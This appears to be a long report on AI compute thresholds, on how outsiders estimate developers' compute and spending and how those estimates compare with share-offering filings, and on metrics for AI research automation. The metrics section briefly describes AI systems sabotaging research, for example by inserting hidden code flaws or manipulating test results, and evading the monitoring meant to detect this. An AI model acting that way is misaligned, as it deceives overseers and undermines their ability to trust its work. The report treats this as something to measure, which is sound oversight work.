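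Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation mostly helps developers behind the frontier catch up, so it weakens a threshold meant to identify models at a fixed level of danger more than one meant to identify frontier models.

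### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a threshold can serve as an "initial filter" for potentially dangerous models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that officials can estimate a model's compute before training begins and verify it afterward, and that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. It also says that a threshold should trigger closer scrutiny and needs a way to be updated.

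*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), from a group of experts Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, reached a similar view. The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says policymakers should be able to change the metric as well as the cutoff value.

This defense works well against growth in training runs, because officials can briefly review ordinary models that cross the threshold and clear them with some extra paperwork. It works less well against rising efficiency, because a capable model may be trained with too little compute to cross the threshold and so never be flagged for review.

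Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, with algorithmic improvements listed as one possible reason. The Act sets no timetable or formula for this. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but that in April the Commission had still not committed to one. Ansari describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. That would reduce the number of models the AI Office has to supervise, but it would also leave out more of the efficient models that critics of fixed thresholds worry about.

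Forecasters have a better reason than regulators to tolerate a fixed threshold. A reported figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP measures the same amount of compute in 2023 and in 2028, so forecasters can convert it to effective compute using whatever value of g they believe, and redo the conversion when a better estimate appears. They run into problems when they learn only that a model crossed the threshold, which may be all that Europe's notices contain, or when they treat a count of models above the threshold as a measure of capability. Suppose 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP one year and 30 do so the next. If g is 3, a model in the second year needs only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a 10^26 FLOP model from the first, so the number of models that meet the first year's standard has probably more than tripled.

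### Other triggers

Regulators who want a trigger that keeps its meaning have four main options.

| Trigger | What it follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that moves on a schedule | A fixed capability, or the frontier | Lawmakers must guess the rate |
| Share of the largest run | The frontier | Someone must know the largest run |
| Capability test | Capability itself | Results come after training |
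| Company spending | The developer's resources | Says little about any one model |

A schedule for lowering the threshold is simple for companies to follow, but its errors compound. If lawmakers lowered a 10^26 threshold threefold each year while training efficiency rose tenfold, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a different approach in an early draft. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so the equivalent compute would have fallen automatically as methods improved. But each developer would have had to predict its model's benchmark performance to know whether the law applied, and legislators replaced the clause with fixed numbers.

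A relative threshold might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run would put that threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company has secretly kept up with the fivefold trend and trained a model with 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the correct threshold would be 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law would not cover even Grok 4. Regulators would therefore need compulsory reports from the largest developers to set the threshold that determines who must report.

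Capability tests address the problem most directly, and European law already allows for them. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, which is only one of the criteria it must consider. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could use this power on ESM3, a protein-design model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the automatic threshold. A compute filter will usually miss specialized models like this. But tests need staff, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks how the AI Office would spread its limited resources if any general-purpose model might need testing. Officials would still want a quick way to decide which models to test first, and compute is the obvious candidate.

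Spending triggers apply to companies instead of models. The FRONTIER Act's test of $1 billion over 36 months would cover a developer's experiments and unreleased models along with its final training runs, which use less than half of research compute. A company can't escape such a test by distilling a model or splitting up a run. Outsiders can also roughly check whether a company meets the test, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use.

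A threshold set in dollars also changes meaning over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have excluded the company in 2023, but by that quarter the company was spending that much every nine or ten days. Falling chip prices have the opposite effect, because they let developers train larger models without reaching the threshold. The final version of SB 1047 applied only to models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. If 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million when a law took effect, the same money would buy 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP three years later at recent rates of improvement. Models trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would then cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law.

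Spending is probably the best trigger for company-wide duties, such as reporting on internal use. For duties tied to a particular model, a low compute threshold followed by a capability test seems better than either alone.

### How a new trigger breaks a series

Any change to the regulatory trigger changes which models appear in the data. If the Commission had raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of 33 covered models would have shrunk to between two and ten, even though no developer had withdrawn a model or slowed down. The average compute of the covered models would have jumped at the same time. A forecaster who knew about the change would discard both shifts and then have to wait at least another year to measure a growth rate.

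A change in the definition of training compute is easier to correct for than a change in the threshold, because companies can calculate the same run's compute under both definitions. When the threshold rises, companies below it stop filing, and nobody can later recover what they would have reported. When it falls, regulators can ask the newly covered companies for past figures, but some won't have kept them. A switch from compute to spending or test scores is even harder to correct for, because no fixed rate converts compute into either.

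Ho and colleagues could link old benchmarks to new ones only because many models had been tested on both, and they excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Regulators who change a compute threshold would probably need similar overlap to link the old and new counts, which they could create by applying both thresholds for two or three years. One year would give the ratio between the two counts but would not show whether they grow at the same rate. Counts of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP almost certainly grow at different rates.

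Revising a threshold breaks the data series, and regulators tend to do it when the technology has changed, which is when forecasters most need continuity. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress under realistic conditions, but when progress was steady it still raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. The simulations did not include threshold changes. If a regulator had also changed the reporting criteria that quarter, an analyst would have had little hope of telling a real acceleration from an effect of the rule change.

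Regulators can avoid most of this by separating the statistics from the legal duties. They could require a short report from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which could include results on a few standard tests. Keeping that threshold fixed for many years would keep the data series consistent, and regulators could still change the threshold for audits, safety plans and other expensive duties as often as they liked. The reports would have to stay very short, because the low threshold would cover more and more models as compute got cheaper.

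## How outside researchers estimate undisclosed figures, and how accurate they are

No government yet collects a short report on every large training run, so forecasters rely on outside researchers who estimate the figures from public evidence. These researchers use different methods for training compute, computing capacity and capability, and one or two inputs cause most of the error in each. In 2026 several AI companies sold shares to the public and had to publish their accounts, so researchers can test some of the estimates for the first time.

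### Training compute from model size and data

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, an outsider can apply the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D in a minute. Meta's technical paper on Llama 3.1 405B gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the total that Meta itself reports.

P must be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which may be far below the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of Europe's threshold. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold.

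The leading American companies no longer publish P or D for their best models, so analysts have to guess a model's size from clues such as the price and speed of its answers. If the guesses for P and D are each typically off by a factor of two, and the two errors are unrelated, the product is typically off by a factor of 2.7.

The formula also fits pre-training much better than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each problem, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter instead of six. Developers rarely publish how many tokens their models generated during training.

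### Training compute from chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization,

where utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B and a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, that gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10 to 25 percent more than the first method. Meta also said the run was productive for more than 90 percent of the time. Taking off a tenth for interruptions brings the range down to about 3.8 to 4.2 × 10^25, so the two methods agree well.

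DeepSeek reported 2.79 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as H100s. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time. The first method gave 3.3 × 10^24, so the two methods agree if utilization was 33 percent, or 35 percent counting only the pre-training hours.

This check is weaker than the one on Llama because it calculates utilization instead of using it as an input. It could still have shown that the published figures were inconsistent. If DeepSeek had claimed 700,000 hours, the chips would have had to run at 132 percent of their peak speed, which is impossible. A utilization of 33 percent shows only that the published hours were enough to train the published model.

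DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chips are faster. Epoch AI uses a peak of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second for an H800 at that precision, which would put utilization at 22 percent. The amount of arithmetic is the same whichever peak speed is used to calculate utilization. But an analyst who combined an 8-bit peak speed with a utilization typical of 16-bit training would overestimate the compute by 50 percent.

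Most developers publish neither figure, so analysts have to assume a utilization. In its study of Chinese developers, Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, which alone makes the highest estimate 2.3 times the lowest. For reinforcement learning, the study's main text gives 5 to 20 percent and its appendix 1 to 10 percent. Hardware-based estimates will therefore get worse as developers do more reinforcement learning, unless they publish more about that training.

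### Computing capacity from electricity and spending

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity over several years. It reported capacity as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into a number of chips.

The researchers first adjust the 1,900 megawatts for rounding, possible misreporting, and a 10 percent chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the chips. The adjusted median is 1,950 megawatts. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts with its share of the server and other equipment, so that power would run 1.34 million chips if they were all H100s, or the equivalent of 2.36 million H100s if they were all newer GB200s. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so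 the researchers assume that the chips it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

That interval is wide, but OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to go from the bottom of the interval to the top in less than five months.

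The same researchers also made the estimate from OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The researchers divided the spending rate at the end of 2025 by the price of a chip-hour and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6 percent below the estimate from power.

The two methods agree less closely a year earlier, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. Using spending for both years implies that OpenAI's capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025, while using power implies 4.5-fold. Methods that agree on the level in one year can therefore still disagree about the growth rate. Epoch AI sensibly prefers power because OpenAI disclosed it directly for the end of each year, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a rate on a particular day.

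The conversion is easiest to follow for Anthropic at the end of 2024. Press reports put its cloud spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending rose along a smooth exponential curve, the rate at the turn of the year was about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI lowers this to $3.58 billion because growth was probably faster later in 2025. At an effective price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent-hour,

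$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents.

The interval is 145,000 to 298,000, and both the price and the shape of the curve are assumptions.

### Computing capacity from chip sales

Google and Meta own most of their chips and use many of them for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers. For these companies, researchers start from chip makers' sales and then estimate how much the AI laboratory gets. By the end of 2025 Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69 percent were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, accounts for 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other, so its share of the total is

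0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%,

or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The two guesses could easily be wrong. Epoch AI describes its equivalent figure for Meta's laboratory as "vibe-sy".

| Developer | Main evidence | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Company's chip counts and prospectus | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.3 |
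| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Chip sales and a guessed share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chip sales and a guessed share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |

The intervals are narrowest where the company has disclosed the most. Researchers base them on their judgment of each input, so the intervals are only as reliable as that judgment.

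Estimates of how much AI compute is running worldwide depend heavily on the assumed installation time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, but only 12 million if it takes two. There is little direct evidence on which is right. The cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year, while overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems for months.

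OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the running total, and the five developers in the table probably used less than half, so world chip sales are a poor substitute for frontier compute. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's stock and kept growing a third faster than the world, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their growth could hardly outpace total chip production, so a forecaster who extrapolates their recent growth into the 2030s needs a reason to expect production to speed up.

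A chip count also misses some improvements in what the chips can do. An analysis listed among Epoch AI's *Publications* in November 2026 found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. An H100-equivalent is a good unit for comparing companies in one year, but a worse one for tracking how the amount of useful work the industry's chips can do changes over several years.

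### How much research compute goes into final training runs

Capacity and spending figures cover everything a developer does with its chips. To estimate a released model's training compute from these figures, a forecaster needs to know what share of research compute goes into final training runs, which produce the models a company releases.

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, could estimate this for two Chinese companies because both disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over four quarters and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, spent $216 million. The companies did not disclose how much of this went into final runs, so the researchers estimated the training compute of each released model and converted it into money:

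cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The researchers matched the spending in each period to models released one quarter later, since companies pay for training before they release a model. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilization, price and undisclosed compute.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final training runs |
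|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Strikingly, the share is this low at companies of very different sizes, but the MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent, with an interval of 6 to 24 percent.

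In theory, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the theory is right.

These figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

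A forecaster can use the share of research compute spending that goes into final training runs to estimate training compute that a company no longer discloses. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025. If 9.6 percent went into final runs, at $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, those runs used about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. With MiniMax's share, the total would be 8 × 10^26. Both totals cover every model that came out of that year's spending, so the largest single run used less. The first estimate assumes that OpenAI's share was the same in 2025 as in 2024.

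### Measuring capability from outside

Researchers can measure what a released model does without knowing how the developer trained it. METR's time horizon is the best-known such measure. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks many times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t)).

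Here t is the time a task takes a person, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. If H is 16 hours and β is 0.7, the model would complete 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

As the example shows, an employer can't infer from a time horizon how long a model can work alone. A business that needs 80 percent reliability would use the four-hour figure, not the 16-hour one. The gap between them depends on β, which may differ between models.

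The measure also gets harder to maintain as models improve. The best public models have reached 27 hours, and a single task of that length takes a skilled person more than three working days. To estimate H accurately, METR needs many tasks longer than H, and it has to pay people to do them. The tasks must also have checkable answers, which excludes much of what professionals do in a month-long project. When METR replaces its tasks, unless it tests some of the same models on both sets, the new figures may not be comparable with the old ones, as when a regulator changes a threshold.

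The Epoch Capabilities Index uses only benchmark scores, so it doesn't require data on how long tasks take people, and it can include models whose size and training compute are known only to their developers. But its points have meaning only within its own scale, which sets GPT-5 at 150, and nobody can say how much more work a model does for each additional point.

For released models, time horizons and index scores are the outside figures that depend least on anything the developer has said.

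### How independent the estimates are

Most of the other estimates depend on the developers in some way. Applying the first method to Llama 3.1 requires Meta's paper, and the estimate of OpenAI's capacity is based on a power figure that OpenAI supplied. If a company gave out a false number, the outside estimate would repeat the error, and its uncertainty interval would be built around the wrong value.

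A leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses that figure but warns that it is potentially biased, since OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small. Press reports of spending pointed to an even lower figure. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, while its estimated power capacity was 74 percent of OpenAI's. The gap may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip.

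The estimates also share inputs. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic uses the mix of Nvidia chips from its OpenAI model, so a mistake about that mix would move both figures in the same direction.

Some inputs come from sources other than the developers. Chip makers publish audited sales, and satellite photographs show when data centers are built. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This estimate gives a lower bound on Anthropic's capacity that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Suppliers' accounts can also reveal information about their customers. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud providers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself.

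Voluntary disclosure appears to have shrunk. In 2023, 44 of 70 notable base models (63 percent) had a compute figure. In the nearest later comparison, Epoch AI's May 2025 count of notable models above 10^23 FLOP, 54 percent had one. The two groups differ, so the fall may not be real, but the missing estimates for the leading models of early 2026 also suggest a decline.

The table of computing capacity shows roughly how much less precise estimates would become if developers disclosed less. Without OpenAI's power figures, researchers would have to rely on its spending, and the top of the interval would be 2.1 times the bottom instead of 1.8 times. If reports of its spending stopped too, the estimate for OpenAI might become as imprecise as the one for Meta.

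### Tests against share-offering documents

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate. However, outside accountants audit the annual figures, and investors who lose money can sue over a material misstatement. An S-1 is a mandatory developer report, and these audits and the risk of lawsuits give companies much stronger incentives to be accurate in it than in anything they send to an AI regulator.

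Anthropic publicly filed for an IPO on October 26, 2026, after outsiders had spent months working with leaked and estimated figures. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives the company's costs and revenue for 2025. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports $5.6 billion of compute costs for the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half, and subtracting the second quarter leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

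| Anthropic figure | Earlier outside figure | Disclosed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | −2% |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| Compute spending, first quarter of 2026 | $3 billion | $3.3 billion | −10% |
| Compute spending, second quarter of 2026 | $6 billion | $5.6 billion | +7% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.4 billion | $4.7 billion | −7% |

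The last row needs some explanation. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter. At a steady percentage growth rate, that implies about $4.4 billion in revenue for the quarter. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) cites the S-1, which disclosed $4.7 billion. The company's annualized figures therefore did not exaggerate its revenue that quarter.

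All five errors are 10 percent or less. The two quarterly estimates of compute spending for 2026 add up to $9 billion, within 1 percent of the $8.945 billion in the filing, because their errors partly cancel. Anthropic's disclosed costs include infrastructure as well as compute, so the categories may not match exactly.

The table mainly shows that the leaks were accurate, not that outsiders can estimate a company's spending to within 10 percent. Journalists got most of these figures from people who had seen the company's own numbers, and the $6 billion was a plan for a quarter that had not ended.

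Anthropic's sales through cloud providers offer a better test of inference. Epoch AI started from a report that Anthropic had paid the providers $360 million in 2025. It assumed that they kept 20 to 40 percent of each sale, and concluded that these sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue. According to the Reuters story on OpenAI's revenue, they made up about half of Anthropic's revenue that year, and the providers kept about 16 percent. Dividing $360 million by 16 percent gives $2.25 billion, which is 49 percent of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue. The leaked payment figure was evidently right, but the assumed percentage was too high, which made the estimate too low by a factor of two.

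The mistake had little effect on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips, because Anthropic's costs already include the computing behind these sales. By contrast, before 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of what customers paid for its models through Microsoft, and since April 2026 it has received no share of those sales. This may explain the $20 billion gap between OpenAI's two revenue figures for September, which a 16 percent commission could not explain. If OpenAI records between nothing and 20 percent of such sales, $20 billion to $25 billion of them would be enough to produce the gap.

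The disclosed costs allow a rough check of Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, though no account of the filing gives a chip count. Anthropic's compute costs in the first quarter of 2026 came to $13.4 billion at an annual rate. At the August 2025 price of long-term contracts, about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent-hour, that would have rented 950,000 to 1.17 million H100-equivalents. This range is an average for the quarter after the date of the estimate, when capacity was still growing, so Epoch AI's median may be somewhat high. Anthropic's custom chips may also have been cheaper than the contracts suggest, which would raise the range. Either way, the result is well inside Epoch AI's interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

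The filing also shows that Anthropic spent nearly half as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, which fits the explanation that its cloud bill was surprisingly low because it added much of its capacity late in 2025.

Epoch AI had also put 90 percent intervals around the leaked spending figures. The interval for 2025 was $5.7 billion to $8.2 billion, which contains the disclosed $7.33 billion. Kanchwala's account implies that the 2024 figure was about $2.4 billion, which also falls inside that year's interval. Two successes are too few to show whether the intervals are the right width, because a researcher whose intervals contained the true figure only 70 percent of the time would still succeed twice in a row about half the time.

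### Where no fair test exists

OpenAI has not filed publicly, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft. That is about $17 billion, slightly more than the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI used for OpenAI's spending on all its cloud providers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the payments to Microsoft may include a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as rent for chips.

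SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed its S-1 in May. In a May 20 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the company's two Memphis data centers had about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Its September model, which uses the S-1, gives 554,000. The close match is only limited evidence that outside estimates are accurate, because the earlier figure already relied on the company's statements about its chips. The researchers may also have seen the S-1 before they published the newsletter, since the programmer Willison (2026) was quoting it that same day.

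The S-1 gave less information about the chips that xAI rents from others. SpaceX combined cloud computing with other infrastructure and disclosed that the total had increased by about $1.8 billion, but not the total itself. Epoch AI could therefore conclude only that cloud spending in 2025 was probably between $1 billion and $2 billion and almost certainly below $3 billion. A filing can comply fully with securities law and still omit figures that forecasters need, because the law exists to inform investors, and few of them need to know how many chips a company rents.

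There seem to be no earlier outside estimates of research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai to compare with their filings. No one can check estimates of revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, either. Trackers put its annualized revenue near $15 billion in August, but FutureSearch found no figure for it in the S-1.

The two methods for estimating training compute have not been properly tested on closed frontier models either. They work well for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published the inputs, but forecasters need them most for models whose developers publish nothing. No developer of a closed frontier model seems to have confirmed or corrected an outside estimate. Until one does, a reasonable forecaster would treat such estimates as uncertain by a factor of two or three when the hardware is known, and by much more when it is not.

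### What the filings add for forecasters

The outside figures had the clear advantage of coming out before the S-1. Epoch AI published the estimate of $6 billion for the second quarter on May 20, 159 days before Anthropic filed the true figure. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so it would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. For most forecasters, the early estimate was therefore more useful than the exact figure, even though it was 7 percent too high.

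The filings are more useful for what they disclose about the future. Willison quotes SpaceX's statement that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity. The arrangement had grown by the time Anthropic filed its S-1, and FutureSearch reports from that filing that the capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Tully counts $630 billion of such contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of them by value.

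Forecasters can use these contracts to see how much computing capacity Anthropic expects to have, which they could not learn from estimates based on past chip sales or electricity use. But the contracts don't guarantee that capacity, because either party could end the original agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and a data center could open six months late.

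## Data that only developers hold: how far AI does AI research

Share-offering documents show how much computing capacity a company has bought, but not how the company uses it. The most important use for forecasters is research. Developers now run large numbers of AI agents that write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, and AI progress could speed up sharply if agents took over enough of this work. AI research automation, the extent to which AI systems do the work of developing AI, is the strongest case for developer reports because a few companies hold most of the evidence about it.

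### Why outsiders would struggle

In the 2026 RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They think frontier developers are best placed to track it, and that inferring it from indirect signals outside the companies would be "far less reliable". They also suggest that planners revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research.

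This is a judgment, and nobody seems to have tested it by comparing outsiders' guesses with a company's records. Language models also drafted most of the RAND report, although human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. But there are good reasons to believe the judgment. Outsiders can't test unreleased systems, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that even for public models, benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic benefits from being seen as the source of the answer, but it is right about this. The speedup also depends on how many agents a company runs, how far its staff trust them with important work, and whether experiments have to wait for chips, none of which METR's time horizons measure.

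Inside data could also show how much automation matters. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a number, r, to describe the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI adds research labor, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. The central estimates they cite for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. To narrow that range, researchers need to know how companies divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Outsiders can estimate the total and, for a few companies, the part that goes into final training runs, but the rest of the split is very hard to see.

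Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic coauthored Chan and Winter's call for governments to consider standardized reporting, under which both companies would have to file reports.

Outsiders do have some evidence. They can count a company's researchers on LinkedIn, and if automation greatly sped up progress, released models would eventually improve faster. But the faster improvement would show up months late, and forecasters couldn't tell from it whether the cause was automation, more chips or a lucky idea.

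### Six of the fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for measuring automation. It proposes 14 metrics, assesses how feasible and commercially sensitive each one is, and recommends four for confidential reporting to governments. The table shows those four and two others that companies could track for themselves.

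| Metric | What the company records | Cost of collecting it | How it could mislead | Suggested for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Low | Larger training runs also raise it | Yes |
| Compute distribution | Compute used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Low to moderate | Companies sort jobs differently | Yes |
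| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Moderate to high | Staff may play down AI's part | Yes |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage or deceive | Moderate to high | Some attempts escape detection | Yes |
| Time allocation | How researchers divide their working hours | Moderate | Hours don't measure output | No |
| Staff survey | Researchers' estimates of the time AI saves them | Low | People misjudge their own speed | No |

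Capital share is the cheapest of the four for governments, since companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. The formula is

capital share = research compute costs / total research spending × 100.

If a company spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 80 percent. If agents replace half the staff and non-compute costs fall to $500 million, the share rises to 89 percent. It would also rise to 89 percent if the company kept all its staff and doubled its compute spending to $8 billion for larger training runs. The metric is the same in both cases, although only the first is automation.

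The way a company divides its compute can help distinguish the two cases. In the first, internal agents would take a growing share, and in the second, training would. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest comparing the compute that internal agents use with the compute that serves customers, because both rise when a company simply grows. Companies probably track most of this already for cost control, but classifying it is difficult. When an agent designs an experiment, runs it and reads the results, an engineer could reasonably log the compute as either experimentation or internal use of AI. A company that wanted to look less automated could log all such work as experimentation.

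To track high-stakes decisions, the company would survey the people involved each time it launched a training run, divided compute among teams or released a model. Respondents would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. This comes closest to measuring who directs the research, but the answers are subjective, and researchers may not want to admit how much of a decision they left to a model.

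Subversion incidents are attempts by an AI system to undermine real research, for example by inserting a hidden flaw into code or manipulating test results. Companies need expensive monitoring to find them. As with near-misses, a rising count could just reflect better detection, and a system that hides its subversion well would keep the count low. The count is the least useful of the four measures for forecasting the pace of progress.

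Time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code to instructing agents and reviewing their work. That would be strong evidence of automation, but staff may object to software that monitors their screens. A survey is easier, but it could miss tasks that AI has fully taken over, because researchers may no longer think of them as part of their job.

Most of these metrics also record automation after it has happened, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using several together.

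### Two companies, two percentages

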